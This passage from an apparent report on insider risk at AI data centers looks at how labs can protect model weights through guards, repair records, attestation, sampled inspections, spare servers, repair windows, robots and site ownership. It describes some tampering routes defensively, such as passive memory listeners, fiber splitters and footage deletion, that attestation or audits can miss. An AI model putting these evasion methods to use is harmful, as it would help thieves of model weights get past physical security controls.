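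In a power failure, the doors are a bigger concern than the hardware holding the weights, because GPU memory loses its contents and encrypted drives stay encrypted. Locks and badge readers need backup power, and the site has to decide in advance which doors stay locked from the outside when that power runs out. The temptation to relax the rules is greatest during the restart, when hundreds of machines may need attention and managers want them back at once. RAND has warned of attackers who cause an outage so that the rules will be relaxed.

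Speed also matters when the emergency is an intruder. Thiergart and colleagues adopt government response times for alarms in protected rooms, which give guards five minutes to arrive where sensitive material is in the open and 15 where it is locked away. A thief copying a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second could take 300 gigabytes in five minutes and 900 gigabytes in 15. A hall of running servers should therefore probably count as open storage. A fast guard response doesn't help against an authorized technician who never triggers an alarm.

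### Guards, locksmiths and access-system vendors

Physical restrictions are least effective against the people who operate them. At Microsoft's data centers, security staff run the alarms, cameras and access-control system, and their control room stores the physical keys and temporary badges. A dishonest guard could let someone in and might also be the person watching the camera that records it.

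Splitting these powers helps. At Microsoft, a separate management team approves access, so a guard isn't supposed to admit anyone without a request on file. Staff count the temporary badges at the start and end of each shift and audit keys and badges daily. AWS supervisors watch its gate officers on camera. Having the guards and the people watching them work for different companies would be safer still, since a single contractor may have hired and vetted both.

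Under the SL5 draft, a contracted guard without SenL-5 clearance can't patrol a Red Zone alone or respond to an alarm there without an escort. A lab that wants a response within five minutes therefore has to vet some guards to the highest level and keep at least two of them on every shift. Otherwise, uncleared guards would break the escort rule every time they responded to a false alarm.

Locksmiths visit rarely, but a key they copy keeps working after they leave. Using it leaves no record in the badge system, although a door sensor may detect the opening. Microsoft bans keys from leaving the site and matches each one to the badge of the person who checks it out. If a key goes missing, the company may change the lock on one rack or door, or as a last resort every lock in the building. These measures wouldn't reveal an extra copy that a locksmith made while cutting the original. A lab could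 reduce the risk by having two staff members watch the work and account for every key blank, or by using electronic locks on the most sensitive racks.

Electronic locks make the lab more dependent on access-system vendors. A vendor's engineer who maintains the software may be able to create a badge, extend an expired one or delete the record of an entry. If the vendor has a remote connection, the engineer can do this without visiting the site. An escort in the GPU hall would see nothing unusual, because an intruder's badge would work normally.

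Equinix insists on installing anything that connects to its access-control system, which keeps its customers' vendors out of that system, but the customers still have to trust Equinix and its suppliers. A lab can limit that trust by putting its rack locks on a separate system from a different vendor, so that a false badge that gets an intruder through the building's doors would not open a rack. The lab can also keep that vendor's remote connection switched off except during approved work, and compare the list of active badges with its own list of approved people.

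## Watching the work and checking the hardware afterwards

Escorts can miss an added device or a swapped part, so a lab needs ways to find out afterwards. Cameras, badge records and sensors on rack doors show who was near a server and when, but the lab has to check the server itself to learn what changed inside it.

### Two sets of records for one repair

Suppose a technician has a half-hour slot to replace a failed network card. The table lists what a careful lab could record, with illustrative response times. The first four rows concern the technician and the rest concern the server.

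| Record | Who reads it, and how soon | What would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Work order | The lab's hardware team, before the visit | A repair on a server with no known fault |
| Badge scans | The operator's control room, within seconds | An entry without a work order, or no exit afterwards |
| Rack-door sensor | The lab's monitoring software, within seconds | The wrong rack, or the right one outside its slot |
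| Camera footage | Guards during an alarm, otherwise a reviewer within a day | A second open server, or a covered lens |
| Chassis sensor | The lab's monitoring software, within seconds | An open server without a work order |
| Serial numbers of parts | The lab's hardware team, before the server returns to work | Any change except the new card |
| Firmware measurements | Attestation software, within minutes of startup | Firmware the lab hasn't approved |
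| Visual or X-ray inspection | An inspector from outside the repair crew, within days, for a sample of servers | An extra component or unexplained tool marks |
| Network test | The lab's network team, over several hours | Traffic to an unknown address, or a weaker signal |

Software can match these records. If the slot runs from 2:00 to 2:30, the technician should badge into the hall shortly before 2:00, then open the rack door and then the server's case. Staff should call if the rack door is still open at 2:50, or if the case is open on the server above, which had no work order.

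Matching works only if the systems record names and times consistently. Kroll's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that badge systems, cameras and alarms often come from different vendors and generations, which leaves blind spots and inconsistent identity data. Kroll sells advice on such problems, but the warning is plausible. If two systems' clocks differ by ten minutes, many legitimate repairs could look suspicious.

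Matching catches people who enter areas where they have no assigned work, but a technician who tampers with a server during a genuine repair produces the same badge scans and door times as an honest one. To detect that tampering, the lab has to rely on the escort, the video and the checks on the server.

There may be no video of the repair. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras from Red Zones in a rule about conferencing equipment, and their draft doesn't make clear whether the ban covers fixed security cameras. If it does, a lab that follows the draft would film the doors but not the racks. It would still have the escorts' log and the motion sensors that the draft requires.

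### What attestation can and can't detect

Some manufacturers ship servers with a signed list of parts, tied to a security chip on the board. After a repair, software reads the serial numbers of the installed parts and compares them with the list. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype built with laptops and servers from several manufacturers. To imitate a swapped component, the team gave the software a parts list from a different machine, and the software detected the mismatch. On an HP laptop, removing the cover disabled the machine until an administrator unlocked it. These demonstrations did not include a skilled attacker trying to defeat the checks.

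A legitimate repair also changes a server's parts, so someone has to update the list of parts. For the Dell servers in the NIST guide, Dell's own technicians do this with a special tool, and Dell signs the new version. A dishonest technician could therefore install a part and create the record that later checks rely on. The lab can keep its own copy of the old list and, if the repair replaced a network card, for example, confirm that only the line for that card has changed.

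Attestation extends the check to firmware. As the server starts, a security chip stores a short fingerprint of each measured piece of firmware, and the lab compares the fingerprints with approved values. But *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that even attestation anchored in hardware measures only the state of the software. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for catching cheats in Linux games, explicitly does not cover eavesdropping on a board's wiring or malicious plug-in cards that read memory directly.

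| What the technician adds | Would the parts list or attestation reveal it? | Another way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A card with the wrong serial number | Yes, if the list includes cards | Reading the label |
| The right card with altered firmware | Yes, if the server measures that card's firmware | Reading the card's memory chip directly |
| A fake card that reports the expected details | Often not, unless the card must prove its identity with a secret key | X-ray, or comparison with a genuine card |
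| A device that only listens to memory traffic | No | Visual or X-ray inspection |
| A splitter on a fiber cable | No | Measuring the light that arrives |

A passive listening device changes no firmware and reports no serial number, so the server's signed attestation looks the same with or without it. Attestation alone therefore wouldn't expose the equipment that researchers used in 2025 to attack confidential computing. A fiber splitter diverts some of the light, which weakens the signal. A drop in signal strength after a visit is a reason to inspect the cable, though a dirty connector can cause the same drop.

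For critical hardware, Thiergart and colleagues recommend physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. An inspector can compare an X-ray of the board with one of an identical board that the lab trusts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying limits on AI training, argues that inspection is promising because most attacks on a chip cause damage that is very hard to hide. That argument doesn't cover a device that is clipped onto a connector and removed before the inspection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that there is a clear limit to how thorough on-site inspections can be and favors hardware that prevents tampering.

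*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes a sensor that could detect some passive devices. It sends a radio signal through the equipment and its surroundings and records the response as a fingerprint, which changes if someone adds or moves an object. An honest repair would probably change the fingerprint too, so the lab would have to record a new one just after the visit it was worried about.

The last check is of network traffic. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping a newly delivered device in quarantine until it passes its tests. A lab can do the same with a repaired server, watching for unexpected traffic before it restores the keys. A compromised device that sends nothing for a month would pass, so the lab has to keep monitoring traffic afterwards. The SL5 draft also includes exfiltration tests, in which an organization checks whether it can get data past its own defenses.

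### Inspecting a sample

X-raying every repaired server would be slow, so a lab might examine only some of them. If it examines a fraction q of serviced machines, and an examination finds tampering with probability d, the chance of catching any given altered machine is q × d. If q is 10% and d is 50%, the chance is 5%.

Someone who keeps tampering risks discovery each time. If each altered machine has an independent probability qd of being found, the probability of finding at least one of n altered machines is 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ.

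| Share examined (q) | Chance an examination finds tampering (d) | 1 altered machine | 10 altered machines | 45 altered machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 90% |

Examining every machine with a poor method does no better than examining a tenth of them with a method ten times as good. A lab with a limited budget may therefore gain more from better inspection equipment than from a larger sample.

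The figures for repeated tampering probably overstate the chance of catching a spy, because detections on different servers are unlikely to be independent. A spy who alters ten servers may use the same device each time, and if the X-ray can't reveal that device in one server, it won't reveal it in the others. If d is 50% because the lab has an even chance of being able to recognize the device at all, the probability of catching the spy never rises above 50%, however many servers they alter.

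The scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* can rely on sampling because a large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to examine only enough to find one of them. A spy in a GPU hall may need to alter only one server, so in the first example the spy has a 95% chance of escaping detection. A 5% risk of prison might still deter a technician who is considering a bribe.

The lab should choose the sample at random after the technician has left. If the crew knows in advance which servers will go to the X-ray room, the real value of q for a dishonest member is zero.

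### What guards, software and colleagues notice

People are not very good at watching cameras. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 professional operators and 31 novices to look for four kinds of behavior in a 90-minute video. Participants detected half of the target behaviors and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalist operators got worse over time, while specialists held steady for an hour and then improved. The footage came from asset protection in heavy industry (Donald and Donald, 2014, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*), so the task was fairly close to watching for theft in a GPU hall.

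Observers also miss more when they have too many screens to watch. In a 1973 study with prison cameras, described in *Looking for trouble*, observers detected 83% of suspicious events on four monitors and 84% on nine, but only 64% on sixteen. A large data center has far more than sixteen cameras. One sensible response is to show a guard only the racks that are open at that moment, and to use guards who specialize in this work.

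Automated video analysis could help, but it has done poorly in independent tests. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, trained simple detectors on normal footage from one place and tested them on several. They averaged 0.70 on familiar scenes and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, they typically raised about 32,000 false alarms an hour, and about 26,000 even on familiar scenes. These figures count single frames at ten per second, so a product that grouped them would send far fewer alerts.

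Newer AI models can follow instructions about what to look for. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on short surveillance clips. When given a list of the relevant kinds of incident, the model caught at most 53% of the abnormal clips in one collection, and 81% of its alarms were correct. With the same prompt but no list, it caught under 5%. Much stronger models are now available, so a lab could probably do better than this.

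The benefit of a list is encouraging, because a repair comes with one that gives the expected steps, the right rack and the right server. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) describes a system already in industrial use that compares video with written safety rules. *YUTELA* (2026), which describes another system, reports average delays of under 10 seconds at the quieter sites, which is fast enough to stop someone from opening a second server.

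The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took trade secrets, shows how badge records can mislead. According to the US indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China. Google detected an upload in December 2023, about a year and a half after the copying began, and Ding gave an investigator an innocent explanation. Google found the earlier copying after it learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a startup. Camera footage exposed the false badge scan once someone had a reason to review it.

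Colleagues may detect more than cameras do. The largest body of evidence concerns workplace fraud, where the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and tips exposed 43% of cases, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, and that 55% of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed about a quarter of the cases.

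These cases include only frauds that someone discovered, and missing money is easier to notice than a copied file. They still suggest that Google's former contractors should have had access to its whistleblower lines, which they were instructed not to contact. A technician is much more likely than a guard to realize that a colleague is doing a repair strangely.

Someone also has to put together the warning signs that different people notice. Kroll argues that insider programs usually fail because this information stays scattered. Contracting scatters it further, because the agency, the operator and the lab each see different signs.

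### Legal limits on monitoring workers

Illinois has one of the strictest biometrics laws in the United States. A private company must give written notice and get a written release before it scans someone's fingerprint, iris or face, and it must publish a schedule for destroying the data. An employer can make the release a condition of the job. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one, but a 2024 amendment stops them from claiming separately for each scan.

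A client can be liable even if a contractor runs the scanners. In 2022 a jury found the railway BNSF liable for fingerprint scans of truck drivers at gates run by another company, and BNSF later settled for $75 million. A lab or operator in Illinois should get its own release from each technician instead of assuming that the agency has one.

California's privacy law covers employees and contractors. Large companies must tell these workers what data they collect, why, and how long they will keep it, and workers can ask to see their own records. The state bans employers from recording in restrooms and changing rooms, and generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Silent video of a rack is therefore easier to justify than a microphone on an escort. From January 2027, state rules will restrict companies that let software replace human judgment in decisions such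 as suspending or dismissing a worker. A lab can avoid much of the burden of these rules by having a person review each alarm before anyone loses their job.

The EU is stricter overall. Its data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people, and regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer, so consent is rarely enough. The employer needs another legal basis and must show that a less intrusive method, such as a badge and code, would not work. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk. With the right safeguards, an employer can probably use cameras lawfully to detect a second open server, but probably not to detect whether technicians are nervous.

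Deciding how long to keep video is harder, because European regulators expect more justification for keeping footage beyond 72 hours, while the typical workplace fraud takes a year to discover. A lab could keep video of each repair longer than routine corridor footage, and keep door records, which are less intrusive, longer still.

### Who keeps the records

At a rented site, the operator usually runs the cameras and the badge system, so the lab may depend on records held by the people it wants to check. A guard who admits an accomplice may be able to delete the footage, and the operator may prefer to keep a breach quiet. A lab that runs its own building has the same problem with its guards.

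The first remedy is to copy every badge scan and door opening, as it happens, to storage that neither the guards nor the operator can edit. A tenant would need a contract that allows this. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later deletion can be detected. Copying doesn't help if a guard switches off a sensor and no record is made, so a gap in the records should raise an alarm. A rack-door sensor on the lab's own system may also still record the visit.

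Software can also detect when someone covers a camera. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) reports no false alarms in about nine hours of footage. A test that short can't rule out nearly eight false alarms a day from each camera, which would overwhelm the guards at a site with hundreds of cameras.

Outside auditors can pick several days at random and trace each entry through the work orders, door records and video. In the fraud study, organizations that used surprise audits had median losses 50% lower, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Well-run organizations may be more likely to hold such audits, so the audits may not account for the whole difference. Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies also give regulators their records of security violations and insider monitoring in a confidential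 annex, because publishing them could help a malicious insider.

Unannounced tests show how people behave, whereas audits examine written records. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that contract guards caught investigators in 14 of 27 attempts to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into US government buildings. Nearly 500 tests by the service itself had a similar failure rate. In later GAO tests at veterans' medical facilities, investigators got into nonpublic areas at 8 of 16 sites, according to GovExec (2026). Hospitals and public offices are more open than a GPU hall, but these results are a good reason to test an operator's assurances before accepting them.

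A lab can test its inspectors too by secretly fitting harmless dummy devices to servers that have just come back from repair. This is the most direct way to estimate d. If the inspectors find 10 of 20 dummies, the best estimate is 50%, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be between 27% and 73%.

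## Reducing the number of visits with spares, deferred repair and robots

Supervising and inspecting repairs takes time and still misses some tampering. A lab can avoid part of the problem by sending fewer people into the GPU hall. Each avoided visit means one fewer person to screen and escort, and one fewer server to check afterwards.

When a part fails, the lab has to get its AI model running again, and a technician may eventually have to replace the part. Software can often handle the recovery alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large training deployment in which software recovered from 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. Any broken hardware still needed attention, but training could continue without someone reaching it quickly.

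### Spare servers

A large training job usually stops when one of its servers fails, then restarts from its last saved state on a replacement. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates how a cluster finds that replacement. The job starts with a few more servers than it needs, called warm standbys, which can take over almost immediately. If they run out, the scheduler adds other idle servers, then interrupts less important work to free more. Warm standbys use power while they wait, whereas the interruptible servers do other useful work until the job needs them.

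In the simulation, a job on 4,096 servers needed only 32 spare servers (0.8% of the job) according to one sentence of the paper, though the next sentence implies 64 (1.6%). The inputs are hypothetical and include an average manual repair time of two days. A lab that let broken servers wait longer would need more spares.

Google keeps a larger reserve. Its Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 AI chips in blocks of 64. When it runs four of the large jobs that are popular at Google, 16 blocks, or 11% of the chips, remain as spares (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The blocks are connected by optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light within milliseconds, so a spare block anywhere in the machine can replace a broken one without anybody moving a cable.

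Keeping enough spares costs more when GPUs work in large groups. In Nvidia's newer racks, up to 72 GPUs can share the calculations for each layer of a model, so one failure can idle the whole group. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) models a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 64. If 32 GPUs fail, each in a different group, the job loses 2,048 GPUs, or about 6% of the cluster, although only 0.1% are broken. Keeping the job at full size would take about 2,500 spare GPUs, most of which would be idle most of the time.

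### Leaving failed parts in place

With enough spares, a lab can leave a broken server in its rack. Keeping faulty machines out of large jobs is already a common response to failures, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster.

Software can also keep using the healthy GPUs around a broken one. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a system that rearranges a model across the remaining GPUs and continues answering requests. Arfeen and colleagues propose something similar for training, in which a group of 64 GPUs that loses two continues with 62 and takes a smaller share of the work. In their simulations, this slowed training by at most about 3% even with many failures, and by under 1% in racks that could supply extra power to the surviving GPUs and remove the added heat.

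Storage engineers had the same idea earlier. *Self-Repairing Disk Arrays* (2015) describes arrays with enough spare disks to need no maintenance during their expected lifetime, partly because a service call could cost more than a new disk. A GPU server costs far more than a technician's visit, so a lab has a much stronger reason to repair a failed one eventually.

In Project Natick, Microsoft left a sealed capsule of servers under water for two years, with nobody able to enter it. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports two explanations: the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people who bump into equipment and pull cables. The trial doesn't show how much each contributed. It also predates today's dense AI racks, and the failed servers stayed off until Microsoft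 retrieved the capsule.

There is other evidence that repairs cause some failures. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes technicians disturbing nearby fiber cables while reaching for a faulty part, which can make working connections lose data. Fewer visits may therefore mean fewer breakdowns as well as fewer opportunities for an insider.

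Liquid cooling limits how much a lab can postpone. A dead GPU can stay in a rack for months, but a leaking hose can't.

### Repair windows

Suppose 100 servers fail each week and every one needs a technician. Repairing them one at a time takes up to 100 entries to the GPU hall. If the lab repairs them all in one weekly visit, it has to supervise only one entry. But if the failures are spread evenly, each failed server waits 3.5 days on average, and about 50 are idle at any time.

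| Repair window | Entries per week | Average wait | Servers idle on average | Servers idle just before the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 7 | Half a day | 7 | 14 |
| Twice a week | 2 | 1.75 days | 25 | 50 |
| Every week | 1 | 3.5 days | 50 | 100 |
| Every four weeks | 0.25 | 14 days | 200 | 400 |

Most of the benefit comes from having any repair schedule at all. A daily window replaces up to 100 entries a week with seven and leaves about seven servers idle. Moving from weekly to four-weekly windows avoids only three more entries a month and leaves another 150 servers idle on average.

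The lab needs enough spares to last until just before a repair window opens, when demand for them peaks. The number of failures also varies by chance. If failures average 100 a week and happen independently, a reserve of 120 servers would run short about one week a year.

The extra delay may be smaller than the table suggests, because ordinary repairs are already slow. Hong and colleagues say physical repairs usually take days, though technicians finish some urgent ones within hours. Arfeen and colleagues assumed that recovering from a hardware failure takes three to five days. If an operator's repairs already take that long, a weekly window might add little waiting, as long as the spare parts arrive in time.

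A single entry can still involve many people. If each repair takes half an hour, 100 repairs take 50 hours of work, or five hours for ten technicians. Each technician would still need an escort, so supervision time falls much less than the number of entries does.

The main gain is that the lab controls the timing. It can schedule its most knowledgeable escorts and move work off the affected racks beforehand. It can also shut down a rack once for several repairs, so the neighboring servers hold no weights while technicians are there. However, the hall is more crowded, so escorts may find it harder to see what each person is doing, and a predictable timetable gives an insider time to prepare.

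Batching repairs also lengthens the delay when a repair fails. At Google, a server undergoes many hours of tests after each attempted repair, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). For a faulty processor, the technician first removes and reinserts it, then replaces it if the fault persists, and finally replaces the motherboard. With weekly repair windows, each failed attempt adds a week. If one attempt in five fails, the average wait rises from 3.5 days to 5.25, and the average number of idle servers from 50 to 75. A lab with infrequent windows might therefore do better to skip reinserting the part and replace it immediately.

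Better diagnosis reduces wrong guesses about which component to repair. HardwareDx, Google's AI system for making that choice, shortened average repair time by 18.3% on servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs and 16.1% on one of Google's own platforms, compared with the rules it replaced. The H100 estimate comes from only 225 repairs and is fairly uncertain. The trial measured repair time, so it doesn't show how many visits the system saved.

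### Exchanging sealed units

A technician can also replace a whole tray, a drawer of processors or switches in a rack. Other workers repair the old tray in a workshop with no access to the lab's network. Nobody has to open a server in the GPU hall, which removes the best opportunity to attach a device or substitute a part there. Before the old tray goes to the workshop, the lab has to erase the tray's keys and either keep its drives or make them unreadable.

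Sending a tray to a workshop for repair moves the risk there, because somebody could tamper with it away from the lab's escorts. The lab has to inspect each returned tray as carefully as new equipment. It also needs enough spares to replace the trays that are away. If 100 leave each week and each is away for two weeks, 200 are always out of service.

Dense racks make these exchanges slower. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* requires a trained technician, who has to power off the tray and disconnect its cables. It also warns that leaving several trays open at once could make the equipment tilt or become unstable, so a crew can't save time by opening every faulty tray in a rack together. Lenovo tells technicians to wear gloves and eye protection when removing the water loop from one of its liquid-cooled servers, and warns of electric shock from spilled coolant.

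Newer racks may be easier to service. According to an engineering blog by manishklach, Nvidia's Vera Rubin design cuts tray assembly time from about 100 minutes to 5.5 and lets technicians service switch trays without a shutdown. Faster swaps would reduce the time technicians spend in the hall. But if the rest of the rack keeps running, they will be working beside machines that still hold model weights.

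Proposals for data centers in space show how much equipment it could take to avoid human visits entirely. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a one-megawatt cluster with a stock of replaceable modules and a reserve unit equal to a tenth of its power. The paper estimates that a module might still need replacing about 70 times a year, and robots would do the work.

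### Meta's robot trials

Meta is testing robots for some of this work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) relays details from an August 2026 WIRED report based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. By that account, Meta has been testing two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics on cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Machines from ABB reseat components at the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio. Meta is also evaluating an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on.

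The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines where a lab might most want fewer visitors. Meta's inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a red warning light from a green one. People also have to open doors for the robots or guide them between buildings, according to tbreak.

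One Meta worker told WIRED that robots might one day take over as much as 80% of the work in certain jobs if they learned to swap cables well. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* changes this to 80% of "human workload", which is much broader. Techstrong.it points out that the worker's figure was not an official projection. A Meta spokesperson said the company needs "more workers, not fewer".

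Even if the estimate proved correct, the remaining 20% would probably include the difficult repairs that require opening a server. Those repairs give an insider the most access. A cabling robot would still reduce the opportunities to fit a splitter or plug in a small device.

No other company seems to have published results since then showing that robots can maintain AI racks unsupervised. In 2024, Hong and colleagues described prototypes that reseat and clean the optical modules in network equipment. Their cleaning robot inspected an eight-fiber cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, but requested human help when it couldn't confirm the parts were clean. An older article, Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?*, describes how the startup TMGcore demonstrated a robot that swapped servers in a tank of cooling liquid. Helen Oleynikova, who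 heads Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

Robots have made more progress as guards than as repair technicians. Fortune (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics told Business Insider that interest from data centers had risen sharply over the past year. Its robot dogs can patrol and film a site, which might replace some guards' rounds but would not reduce repair visits.

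### Who becomes an insider instead

Replacing technicians with robots doesn't eliminate the risk of bribery, because the people who maintain and control the robots might accept a bribe. Robots also break down, so the manufacturer's engineers need access to them, possibly inside the GPU hall. If a robot replaces ten technicians and needs one engineer, the lab has fewer people to vet, but if it needs frequent attention, the lab may be replacing technicians it knows with engineers whom it doesn't know and the vendor selects.

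Some robots also have remote drivers. Hong and colleagues include these robots in their second level of automation, between devices that assist technicians and machines that complete whole tasks with little supervision. A driver can see the hall and touch equipment through the robot without passing a guard or metal detector. The lab should screen drivers as it would technicians with the same access. Otherwise it could repeat Microsoft's mistake with digital escorts, who supervised remote engineers without understanding the engineers' work.

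The supplier of a robot's software may have wider access than any technician, because one malicious update could affect every robot of the same type. An attacker who controlled the robots could disconnect many servers or film the layout of the hall. To steal weights, the attacker would usually also need someone to collect a drive or load a tampered part into the robot. Whoever stocks the robot's spares could load such a part, so they are insiders too.

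A lab can limit this damage with controls that the robot's software can't override. Rack locks could run on a separate system and open only for an approved work order. A robot fixed to one rack or row can't reach the rest of the hall. Driving a robot remotely could require a second person's approval, and the lab could test each update on one robot before installing it on the others.

Robots may also leave better records than people. Hong and colleagues expect a repair robot to track which cables it moves and how much force it applies. But an attacker who controls the robot could falsify its records, so the lab would still need independent cameras and door sensors. The Microsoft researchers left the security of these systems for future work.

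The software that assigns repairs needs protection even if people carry out the repairs. Someone who altered a system like HardwareDx could invent a fault in a chosen server and send an accomplice to fix it. The work order, badge scans and door times would all match. To detect this, the lab would need to compare the diagnosis with the server's original error records, stored where the attacker couldn't change them.

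### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing the whole building to need fewer people and connections. These data centers would only run finished models (inference) and would be designed to meet SL5. The design separates the system into strict compartments connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. It also uses formal methods to prove mathematically that the most sensitive components and the rules for passing data between compartments work as intended.

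The software stays fixed and physical access is restricted, whereas an ordinary data center changes constantly, and each change can require a new connection, part or visitor. Comer and Young (2026) appear to describe the same project in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, and they make some of the compromises clearer. They chose "minimal on-site presence", tight limits on what enters the building, and a service that can tolerate delays and interruptions. If users can wait, a failure is less likely to become an emergency that brings in an unfamiliar engineer at night.

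RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but considers it unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access. A public chatbot has to serve millions of people without long interruptions, and its developer wants to update it often. An intelligence agency might accept an older model and slower answers for better protection. Emergency responders could probably tolerate fixed software too, but they would need spare capacity to keep the service available during a crisis.

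According to RAND, a developer could build such a data center today with proven technology. It recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the costs and repair schedule of a working site are still unknown. The design covers only inference, so a lab would still have to train the model elsewhere, in a hall where researchers change the software and technicians replace parts. Any copy of the weights left there would have only that hall's protection.

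## What changes when an AI lab owns the building

A lab that owns and runs its building can decide that broken servers will wait a week, or that visitors may use only the lab's tools. A tenant has only the authority its contract provides, and an operator with many customers will usually prefer to run every hall the same way.

### Four arrangements

There are two common arrangements between renting a few racks and owning a campus. A lab can lease a whole building that an operator runs, or have partners build and run a campus for it alone. The table shows who would typically hold each power if the lab negotiated no special terms.

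| | Shared colocation | Whole building leased from an operator | Campus built for one lab, run by partners | Site the lab owns and staffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the workers | The operator and its agencies, while other tenants send their own people | The operator and its agencies | The partners and their agencies, with a few lab staff | The lab, though agencies pick the contractors |
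| Who sees the screening files | Each worker's employer | Each worker's employer | Each worker's employer | The lab for its employees, agencies for the rest |
| Who sets the entry rules | The operator for the building, the tenant for its cage | The operator | The partners, often with the lab's advice during design | The lab |
| Who holds the badge and camera records | The operator | The operator | The partner that runs the site | The lab or its guard contractor |
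| Who can remove someone today | The operator | The operator | The partner that runs the site | The lab |

Ownership affects screening files least, because an agency keeps its workers' files whoever owns the building. It has more effect on what a lab can do once it has doubts about someone.

Suppose the lab learns at 3 p.m. that a technician due on shift at 4 may be working for a foreign state. If the lab owns the building, it can cancel the technician's badge immediately. If it rents, it has to call the operator, which may ask for a reason the lab isn't free to give and may need to find a replacement before it agrees.

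### How the labs run their sites now

Oracle runs OpenAI's campus in Abilene, an example of the partner-run arrangement. OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* describes a senior OpenAI employee who must be on site five days a week. The lead diagnoses difficult failures and coordinates repairs with Oracle's operations teams and the manufacturers' vendors. The lead also writes maintenance procedures, plans spare parts and mentors technicians, including those of partner companies.

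OpenAI therefore has some control over how people repair its machines, and someone on site who would recognize a strange repair. But one person working 40 hours a week is present less than a quarter of the time, and OpenAI may or may not have other staff there. The advertised duties concern reliability, and the advertisement doesn't specify who approves Oracle's technicians, who keeps the door records or whether the lead can order someone off the floor.

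Anthropic uses several arrangements. It offers its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 it announced that the cloud company Fluidstack would build data centers for it in Texas and New York. These are custom-built, so they resemble Abilene more than ordinary colocation.

A lab that uses so many buildings can still apply some rules everywhere. In December 2025, Anthropic was advertising for a *Data Center Security Engineer* to set rules for storage drives across "a wide variety of infrastructure platforms". The engineer plans how to encrypt the drives, defines the stages a drive goes through, such as new and sanitized, and makes sure staff log every move from one stage to the next. These rules apply whoever runs the building, but local operations teams still have to follow them. The engineer also has to make sure those teams understand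 the rules and that the rules don't slow down new installations too much.

SpaceXAI comes close to the fourth arrangement at Colossus 1 in Memphis, although it has used contracted guards there. Anthropic, a competitor, rents the same building from SpaceXAI.

Meta and Google are the most experienced data center owners among the AI labs, yet both have relied on contractors inside their campuses, including Milestone's logistics workers at Meta and agency technicians at Google. Legal ownership also doesn't always show who controls a site. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of its Hyperion campus. Meta leases the campus back and manages the property, so for insider risk Hyperion is still a Meta site.

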